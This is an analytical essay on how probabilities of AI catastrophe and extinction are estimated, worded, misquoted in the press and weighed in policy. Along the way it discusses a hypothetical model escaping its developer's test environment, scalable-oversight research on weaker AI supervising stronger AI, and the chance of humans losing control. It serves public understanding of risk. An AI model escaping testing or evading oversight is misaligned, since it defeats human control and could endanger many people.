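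This seems right about the decision itself, but the amount of evidence matters for what to do next. Suppose one expert bases a 25% estimate on 250 failures in 1,000 trials, and another bases the same estimate on one failure in four trials. One more failure would move the first estimate to 25.1% and the second to 40%. The minister might sensibly pay for more research before acting on the second estimate, while more research would hardly change the first. Bayesians can report this difference and still use probabilities, by stating how much evidence each estimate rests on.

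Lohn concedes that experts may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, because they have had less practice with them. He argues that the main aim is to describe the risk more clearly, and accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool.

### Combining experts who disagree

The method is harder to use with more than one expert. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% and resolves the conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

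| How the analyst treats the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

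Belief can range from 3% to 32% for the same expert estimates of 15% and 20%. The 4.2% is lower than either estimate because the rule treats each expert as an independent source of strong evidence against catastrophe. Two experts who have read the same papers are not independent, and multiplying their views counts the papers twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for such cases, a method similar to averaging. It gives a Belief of 5.2% when the experts are 30% reliable.

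Dempster's rule can also give absurd answers when experts strongly disagree. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumor. Under the rule, a tumor becomes certain because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Yager's rule would assign 99.99% to ignorance, which describes the situation better but is of little use in treating the patient. Lohn acknowledges that such results are an important shortcoming.

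The more familiar rules for pooling probabilities can also give different results, so this objection is not decisive. But an organisation that publishes a combined Belief should also publish the experts' separate answers and the rule it used to combine them.

### "Very low" and "low" in AI risk reports

AI developers have mostly described risk in words rather than numbers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and the European Union's Code of Practice accepts words such as "moderate" as risk estimates. Without numerical definitions of "very low" and "low", a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or increased a thousandfold.

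The experiments with the IPCC's sentences suggest that vague words could also work against a developer. If readers take "rare" to mean 10%, some may take a "very low" risk of catastrophe to mean several percent, even if the company means about 1 in 100,000. Others may conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

A single rating also combines the size of the risk with the strength of the evidence, which the IPCC reports separately. For example, in its review of the February 2026 report, METR accepted the "very low" rating but not the evidence given for it. With separate scales for risk and confidence, Anthropic and METR could have recorded the same level of risk and different levels of confidence, and readers would have seen immediately what they disagreed about.

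The IPCC's likelihood terms would not work for AI catastrophes, because nearly all the probabilities a developer might call acceptable are below 1%, and the IPCC scale makes no distinctions below that level. A developer could instead define its words by powers of ten and print the range next to the word every time. For example, "low" could mean a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and "very low" one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

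A developer that can tell a risk has risen from "very low" to "low" must have some idea of the size of each, so it has some basis for such numbers. If it is unsure which category applies, it can give a range that covers both.

### One estimate written badly and well

Take the earlier invented estimate for a model that escapes from its developer's test environment and causes a catastrophe. A developer might report it like this:

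> Thanks to our robust safeguards, the risk of a catastrophe from an escaped model is very low (0.0002%).

The sentence doesn't define a catastrophe or give a period, and the percentage looks like a measurement. A better version, with further invented details, would be:

> We estimate how often one of our current models will escape from testing and cause at least a million deaths within five years of escaping. Our median estimate is 2 in a million per year, and our mean is about 3 in 100,000. If the errors in our five inputs are unrelated, the 90% interval runs from 1 in 22 million to 1 in 12,000. If the errors all go in the same direction, the upper end is about 1 in 200. We took the rate of escapes from incident reports and two other inputs from drills and tests. The last two inputs, which matter most, are the judgements of eight specialists, whose separate answers are in the appendix.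 We have low confidence in this estimate, which does not cover stolen models, deliberate misuse or models more capable than those we have now.

This is too long for a news story, so the developer should also write the short version itself, rather than leave a journalist to pick out the 2 in a million:

> The yearly risk is probably below 1 in 12,000 but could be as high as 1 in 200, and the most important inputs are expert guesses.

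## How single figures are used in public debate

People will shorten a risk estimate when they quote it, however carefully it was worded. They may leave out the date by which the harm could occur or name a different harm, and they sometimes attach a probability to a calculation that did not produce one.

### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the physicists planning the first atomic bomb considered whether it might set the air on fire. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, would let the work go ahead only if the chance of this was below three in a million. People still quote the figure, but it probably did not come from a calculation.

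Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of the bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and make more nuclei fuse. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to cross the country by train to tell Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical physicists, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work, and that Teller and two colleagues then did more detailed calculations. They concluded that there was no danger, even on very generous assumptions about how hot the bomb would get.

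The question was whether burning air would produce energy faster than it lost it. According to the project's 1947 official history, the losses would be greater "by a reasonable factor" at any temperature, so the fire would go out. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* posted online in 2020, Bethe explained that the sun can still keep burning because its radiation escapes so slowly that the center stays hot.

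This result is a safety margin, not a probability. To get a probability, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the physics or the arithmetic was wrong. Bethe said that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," and denied that the project had ever used a threshold of three in a million.

Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview that Compton had never seen the later calculations and was still worried when he spoke to Buck. Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

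"Simply impossible" is slightly too strong, though. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee after the war only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". By Ord and colleagues' rule, some risk remained because the calculations could have been wrong. Designers at Los Alamos did make a serious error in 1954, when they badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo. Three in a million might have been a sensible allowance for such a mistake, but there is no sign that anyone arrived at the figure that way.

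Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) revived the Compton story for AI in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They suggest calling the probability that humans lose control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant". They call the story apocryphal, but then say that Compton's estimate made him support the first bomb test and that better estimates for AI would be similarly important for policy. Max Tegmark, one of the co-authors, had earlier helped to propose the bound of one in a trillion per year on accelerator disasters.

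By now the figure has three values and two meanings:

| Account | Figure | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Nautilus | Three in a million | The limit below which Compton would let the project proceed |
| Horgan | Slightly less than one in three million | The odds Compton had calculated |
| Engels and colleagues | Less than three in 100,000 | An estimate by Compton and his colleagues |

The highest value is 90 times the lowest. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the highest value corresponds to roughly 70,000 expected deaths and the lowest to roughly 800.

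Engels and colleagues cite two better precedents than the Compton figure for using numbers in safety policy. American limits are 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage in a reactor and 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft fatalities. Unlike the Compton figure, both specify a harm and a unit of exposure. The "Compton constant" also needs a unit, and the researchers define it as the chance of failure in a single round of oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. If that chance were 10%, people would probably have lost control after seven rounds. Seven rounds could take seven years or seven months, so the researchers also propose a "control half life", which accounts for how often the rounds occur.

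"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" calculates how often oversight would succeed in four simple games at one particular gap in ability between the overseer and the AI. The results range from 9.4% to 51.7%. Someone could subtract the lowest result from 100% and announce that AI has a 91% chance of escaping human control. Engels and colleagues did not estimate that probability, known as the Compton constant, and they say that doing so would require more realistic tests.

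### "The end of the decade" and "the next decade"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his words alongside the reply from Evan Hubinger, who agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years. He gave no probability either.

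Coxon's deadline was around 2030 and Hubinger's was September 2036. Only Hubinger gave a probability. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept Hubinger's time span, but Axios opened its article by saying that all three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade".

Other writers merged the two statements. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon in the headline, although the article kept their statements apart. A column in The Irish Times attributed the combined forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticized such figures and quoted Hubinger correctly, but then restated his estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing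 'All Humans'*, gave the right deadline but omitted "more than" from the headline.

| Where | Who made the forecast | Chance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | Coxon | None given | End of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Maxwell's headline | An Anthropic researcher | 10% | Within 10 years |
| Chen's headline | Coxon | 10% | By 2030 |
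| The Irish Times | A "whistleblower" | More than 10% | By 2030 |
| Shendruk's restatement | Hubinger | More than 10% | By 2030 |

Moving the deadline changes the forecast a lot. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years means 3.4% by the start of 2030, while 10% by the start of 2030 means about 27% over ten years. Nobody can work out Hubinger's figure for 2030 from his post, because he gave a minimum and did not say how the risk was spread over the decade. His figure for 2030 could be very low if he expects the dangerous systems to arrive in the 2030s.

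Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low, as NDTV reported, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI systems. This doesn't change his estimate, which presumably allows for superintelligence never arriving. But a reader who sees only the number could think he was talking about today's chatbots. Maxwell's summary included the point about current risks, but it also said the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from Hubinger's original post.

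Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* explained that the estimate was Hubinger's own and that Anthropic had not officially adopted it, but it also put quotation marks around a sentence he had not written, about a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans". Read literally, that might mean a 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, a much weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does.

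Coxon's post spread furthest, and it contained no probability. One Fortune article (2026) reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, while another reported more than 100 million views. The second figure implies a smaller audience, since one person can view a post many times. Fortune also noted that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, and that the main novelty was how many people saw it.

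### Hinton's "wild guess"

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, recently put the probability at 10% to 20%. Hinton has also qualified this estimate, telling CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling.

His range of "10% to 20%" is therefore not an uncertainty interval, but quoting it without his comment can easily give the impression that he calculated it.

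An NDTV article says Hinton estimates a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. As support, it quotes him telling the BBC, "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me." That sounds more like a response to someone else's figure than an estimate of his own. If he was commenting on Hubinger's estimate, a reader who counts Hinton and Hubinger as separate sources is partly counting the same number twice.

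Writers have also defined Dario Amodei's estimate in different ways. Engels and colleagues cite him as giving 10% to 20% for losing control of AI. Scribner reports 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Shendruk lists 10% to 25% in a table of p(doom) values and defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction. People could lose control of AI without dying out, and a catastrophe could kill many people without either happening, so at most one of the three descriptions can be exactly right.

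Even a warning without a number can change when someone summarizes it. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The headline refers instead to extinction. Christiano may well think that loss of control would lead to extinction, but readers need to know that this is a further step.

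### Misquoted surveys

Survey questions are written down, so anyone can check whether a speaker has reported them correctly. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, appeared on TVW, a public-affairs channel in Washington state. He described the median view among the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it.

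The 10% figure is correct for the December 2024 round, but AI Impacts asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A researcher who saw a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone and a 9% chance that it would take control and leave people alive should therefore have answered 10%. Scher also added the condition "if we keep building it", which was not in the question but is probably a fair reading of it, since it asked about future AI advances.

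It is unclear how much difference the wording made, because some researchers may expect any permanent loss of human power to end in extinction. Scher could have avoided the problem by taking about a second longer to say "kills or permanently disempowers us".

The Delphi study of 24 AI risks is even easier to misread, because a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and COVID-19 killed that many within its first year. Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone includes a chart of the study's results, the highest of which is 21.5%. The chart correctly labels them as estimates of "catastrophic harm", but a reader who has just seen the headline could mistake 21.5% for the chance of extinction by 2030.

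NDTV gave the thresholds for deaths and money, then reported that the experts saw "a 10 per cent chance" of a catastrophe. But one risk alone had a 21.5% chance of causing one, so NDTV understated the study's result, even though its article was meant to convey alarm.

Sceptics also misquote surveys. An Irish Times column contrasted a forecast of 30.5% with one of 0.38% and quoted the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks such predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But some of the 80-fold difference arises because the forecasts were for different outcomes and dates. The 30.5% came from nine forecasters and was for a catastrophe that kills *most* of humanity by 2200, while the 0.38% was for complete extinction by 2100. The column also credited the 0.38% to a study of superforecasters "and other experts", although it was the superforecasters' median. The AI experts' median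 was eight times higher.

Shendruk made a different mistake when she cited the paper by Grace and colleagues to support her claim that experts guess no better than anyone else. In the passage she quoted, Grace and colleagues acknowledge only that the surveyed researchers did not seem to be accurate forecasters across the range of questions, and inaccurate forecasters can still do better than the public.

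### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council questioned AI companies about these risks. The council was considering several bills, including one for a city-run "kill switch". Kevin Dugan of *The Wall Street Journal* reports that the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, asked the executives to "quantify the risk" in the worst-case scenario.

Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said that she didn't know the chance of a catastrophe, and that it did not matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". According to The Indian Express, she also said that companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that they could keep it under human control.

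Dwyer was right about the three figures she chose. A 1% chance of killing everyone means about 80 million expected deaths, and no regulator would license a power plant at that risk. But all three figures are far above any level a company might defend. One person might consider a case for control extremely strong if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, while another might insist on 1 in a million. If losing control meant extinction, those chances would mean eight million and 8,000 expected deaths respectively, so the percentage matters a great deal in deciding whether a case is strong enough.

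Dwyer also avoided saying where OpenAI's own models stand. A company that considers 1% unacceptable and continues to train models presumably thinks the risk is below 1%, or that it can reduce the risk before the models become dangerous, but she didn't say which. Menin also asked about remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told Politico that the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI. Dwyer replied that some risks are clearly unacceptable, but she gave no figure, so the council could not tell which ones she meant.

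Menin's question about "the worst-case catastrophic scenario" was hard to answer usefully because she didn't define the harm, the time period or the models covered. Four companies could have given figures that nobody could compare. She might have learned more by asking for the yearly chance that a model now in use would contribute to more than a million deaths, along with the range and the evidence behind it. A company that refused to answer such a specific question would at least have had to explain why.

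Coxon, who also testified, said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI", which *could* end in extinction. He thus put the chance of losing control above 50% but gave no probability of extinction and no date. The Indian Express nevertheless introduced his testimony by saying that he had repeated his warning of extinction by the end of the decade. A reader could combine the two statements and wrongly conclude that Coxon had claimed a better than even chance of extinction by 2030.

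### What people use the figures for

Scher had a good reason to cite a survey on television. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, had put the risk above 75% in a review of Carlsmith's report, but viewers could dismiss that figure as the opinion of a group that campaigns on the subject. The survey's median of 10% is much lower but more persuasive, because most of the AI researchers who answered have no connection with MIRI. It is also high enough to support Scher's argument, since few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

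Coxon used no number in his appeal for a slowdown. He urged researchers at AI companies to demand different conditions, and wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he had offered the public no documents, specific examples of negligence or proposed legislation. A percentage would not have answered that objection, because regulators can investigate an ignored warning or an unsafe training run but can do little with someone's overall level of worry.

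People who doubt the danger can also use the figure against the companies. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, does not believe that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He was angry because Hubinger and Marks apparently do believe something close to it, and their employer continues its work. This argument works even if the 10% figure is wrong, just as firing a gun believed to be loaded into a crowd is terrible even if the gun turns out to be empty.

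Newport then overstated what the researchers had said. He wrote that they were building a weapon they "likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying", although "more than 10%" does not mean "likely". He also claimed that they had declared no interest in stopping. Hubinger's statement was alarming but not a threat. He had written that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

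Others attack the number to dismiss the danger. Shendruk calls Hubinger's estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as scams and blackmail with AI-generated images. She is right that nobody measured the 10%, but the lack of data does not show that the risk is small. It makes an estimate of 0.01% hard to defend too. She also notes correctly that religious predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be left to check it.

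The Irish Times instead made a joke of the figure, telling readers that the odds of humans still existing in 2030 were almost 90%. The American government had once used a figure of "one in five billion" a year to reassure people about nuclear power. The Irish Times writer drew a sort of reassurance from a one in ten chance of extinction by stating the chance of survival.

People treat a high estimate as evidence of honesty. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* said that Hubinger's number was newsworthy, whether or not it was correct, because someone paid to work on the problem was willing to state it publicly. The article added that a personal estimate of an unprecedented event is not a measurement.

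Axios reported that critics suspect companies of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor them. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from increasing the company's value. Giving up that much money is strong evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risk. Axios wrote that ignoring people who have seen unreleased models would be reckless, but acknowledged that outsiders could not validate their warnings.

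### Questions to ask about a quoted figure

A reader who comes across a striking probability can ask the following:

1. **What exactly has to happen?** Scribner notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control.
2. **By when?** A risk with no deadline can only be compared with another that has none.
3. **Is it a best estimate, a minimum or a limit?** Shendruk's table lists Altman's p(doom) as "above 0%", which is true of almost anything.
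4. **What does it assume?** The speaker may be taking for granted that governments do nothing, or that companies continue at their present speed.
5. **Who said it first, and in what words?** The original is often a single sentence that takes less time to read than an article about it.
6. **What is it based on?** It could come from accident records, a model, a survey or a gut feeling, and each needs a different kind of checking.
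7. **How much do other qualified people disagree?** In Scribner's list, one AI safety scientist gives 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.
8. **Would the speaker's conclusion change if the figure were ten times lower?** If so, the speaker needs good evidence for the figure. If not, ask for the reasons that would remain without it.

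## How much weight policy should give to an AI extinction probability

Even a correctly quoted estimate may be a poor basis for a law. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not rely on such figures. They republished the essay in 2026, when extinction was suddenly in the news, and said the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

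They oppose using extinction probabilities to justify public policy, above all restrictions on AI development, but they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and both think forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects can help policymakers. They also accept extinction forecasts as academic work or as a guide to private decisions.

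### Reference classes, theories and guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is induction from a reference class, a set of similar past events. A car insurer, for example, can use accidents among drivers in the same city. Choosing a different set of drivers might change its estimate by 20%, but the estimate would still be accurate enough to run a business. Political events are harder to classify. No country had left the euro when people were forecasting a Greek exit in 2015, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting skill, suggested treating an exit as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI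 or lose control of it.

The number of people AI has killed so far is no better a guide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that there are too few deaths to show a reliable trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

A probability can also be deduced from a theory, as it can for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to impacts so large and rare that nobody has seen one. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Carlsmith's six-step argument has the form of a deduction, but he had to estimate every probability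 in it by judgement.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts answered between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, for example that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

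### Track records and rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another, so a forecaster's good record may not make up for being unable to explain an estimate. Few people would believe someone very good at calling elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on statistical grounds that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of never giving a probability below 1%. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom has this habit and would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that showing with 95% confidence that she was the worse forecaster would take around a trillion forecasts using the Brier score, or around 100 million using the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

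That conclusion is too strong. The totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions and the calculation averages all their scores, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the tiny difference on rare ones. Someone who looked only at her 1% forecasts would need far fewer questions. Among 300 independent events that each had a 1% chance, at least one would happen 95% of the time. If each event really had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen, which would start to reveal her habit of giving such events 1%. But it is hard to find 300 questions that resemble human extinction, so the main obstacle here too is the missing reference class.

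Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that extinction estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score could also push estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rules out an event that then happens. But they concede in a footnote that the score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range of beliefs. A policymaker who wants the expected number of deaths needs that mean, so this part of the effect is hardly a bias.

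The best forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, which is weak evidence about extinction but makes it harder to assume that forecasters exaggerate. Narayanan and Kapoor choose not to examine possible reasons for underestimation. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom because of a high estimate have to defend that estimate, and that nobody is using low estimates to justify such restrictions.

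### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts them, because in a liberal democracy it should not limit their freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, many people will lose something useful, and a median expert estimate of a 5% chance of extinction does not give them the explanation they are owed.

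Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that policymakers understand the numbers as the experts meant them. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

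Narayanan and Kapoor are right to demand reasons, and nuclear regulators meet that demand better than AI forecasters do. A critic of the Reactor Safety Study could look up the assumed failure rate of a pump and dispute it. But the same demand applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy claims. They write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an event with no reference class. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody could estimate the risk.

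### The number left in the decision

Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, made a similar point in a direct reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argued that everyone who recommends a policy has some model of what will happen, including people who refuse to give a probability. As with the minister's $1 billion safeguard, the decision implies a probability, and stating the number lets others challenge it.

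One of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows that numerical estimates can expose inconsistencies that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. A sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, which the sceptic gives a 1% chance of happening. Hickman calls this a tenfold increase, but it is a thousandfold one. The figures are also inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes 1 in 100,000 to the total, ten times the sceptic's original estimate.

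Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Crewed landings on Pluto and in the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both very unlikely, but a space agency would want to know the difference, and he argues that percentages express it better than a growing list of adverbs. If Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader will do better in the long run using that figure than a random number. Alexander sees no practical reason to deny that 17% is the chance of impeachment.

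He answers the objection that nobody knows enough about AI by saying that a probability does not have to show how much evidence supports it. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask, or use Lohn's Belief and Plausibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about unique events in principle, so their disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The trader can trust Samotsvety's 17% because others have scored many of the team's similar forecasts. Alexander admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics. His argument is a good reason to let experts state their estimates, but a minister can't use it to decide whether to believe the expert who says 1% or the one who says 20%.

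### Uncertainty is not safety

Some people go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and treat ignorance as a reason to carry on. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody could have foreseen the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that we should go ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and few people would find that uncertainty comforting.

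Alexander also uses two estimates, neither of which he accepts, to show how easily the choice of reference class can produce the desired answer. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

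Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a similar weakness. He says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% probability. But if AI could lead to extinction, continued survival much as now, or a far better life for everyone, treating these outcomes as equally likely gives extinction a one-in-three chance. The answer depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Alexander finds this same flaw in the argument that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred scenarios.

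Wide disagreement among experts also doesn't justify assuming that the risk is zero. The commentator Richard Hanania notes that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But if the true risk were equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 25%, the average would be 12%. To get a risk near zero, a policymaker would have to give almost no weight to most of the researchers' answers.

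### When 1%, 10% and 20% call for the same action

OpenAI's witness at the New York hearing said it didn't matter which of these figures was right, because all were unacceptable. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1 in 10. He thought that someone who put it at 1 in 100 should still treat it as a global priority. A reader of Hanania's post thought policy should be very similar whether the risk was 2% or 17%.

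A short calculation shows when this is true. Let *V* be the value of everything that extinction would destroy and *p* the probability of extinction without some measure. Suppose the measure removes a share *r* of the risk and costs a share *c* of *V*. On average, it is worth buying if

p × r × V > c × V

*V* cancels, so the measure breaks even at

p = c / r

| Cost, as a share of what is at stake | Break-even risk if the measure removes half the risk | If it removes a tenth | If it removes a hundredth |
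|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 4% | 20% | Never worth it |

A government should buy everything in the top row whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 20%. These measures can be expensive by ordinary standards. If only people now alive count, and each life is worth $1 million (an invented figure), *V* is about $8 quadrillion. A $100 billion safety program that removed a tenth of the risk would then break even if the risk of extinction were 1 in 8,000. The superforecasters' median estimate, 0.38%, is about 30 times that.

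The extinction probability matters much more when the policy is a long pause in AI development. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million additional deaths, equal to 0.75% of the people alive. If the delay removed a tenth of the extinction risk, it would save more lives than it lost only if that risk were above 7.5%. It would therefore be worthwhile at 10% or 20% but not at 1%. If it removed half the risk, the threshold would be 1.5%.

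Narayanan and Kapoor fear that even a 1% estimate would commit governments to drastic measures such as stopping AI development. On these invented figures it would not, because even the delay that halved the risk would do slightly more harm than good. But if the loss *V* includes 8 trillion future people, the delay that removes only a tenth of the risk breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 13,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. People who agree on the probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they value future generations differently.

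The assumed reduction in risk usually gets less attention than the risk itself. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who advises a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, defends such work. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, which is a tenth of the risk if the risk is 1%, but only 1/200 of it if the risk is 20%. The eight million depends entirely on this reduction, which Gowers assumes and does not try to estimate.

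### What the estimate assumes about policy

Using a survey median for *p* causes another problem, because *p* has to be the risk *without* the measure. Some people who give low estimates may expect governments to step in, as another reader of Hanania's post pointed out. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% without regulation and 1% with it, and is 90% sure that governments will regulate. The overall estimate is then 1.9%. If a minister decided not to regulate because that figure was low, the risk would be 10% by the forecaster's own estimate.

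To judge a measure against AI extinction, a policymaker needs two estimates of the risk, one with the measure and one without it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids as an example. If astronomers are sure that we would deflect any large asteroid, they can put the risk of extinction near zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection program. Analysts can work out what the asteroid risk would be if nobody acted. The reader saw no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a good product. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks collected both kinds of estimate, but for catastrophes far smaller than extinction.

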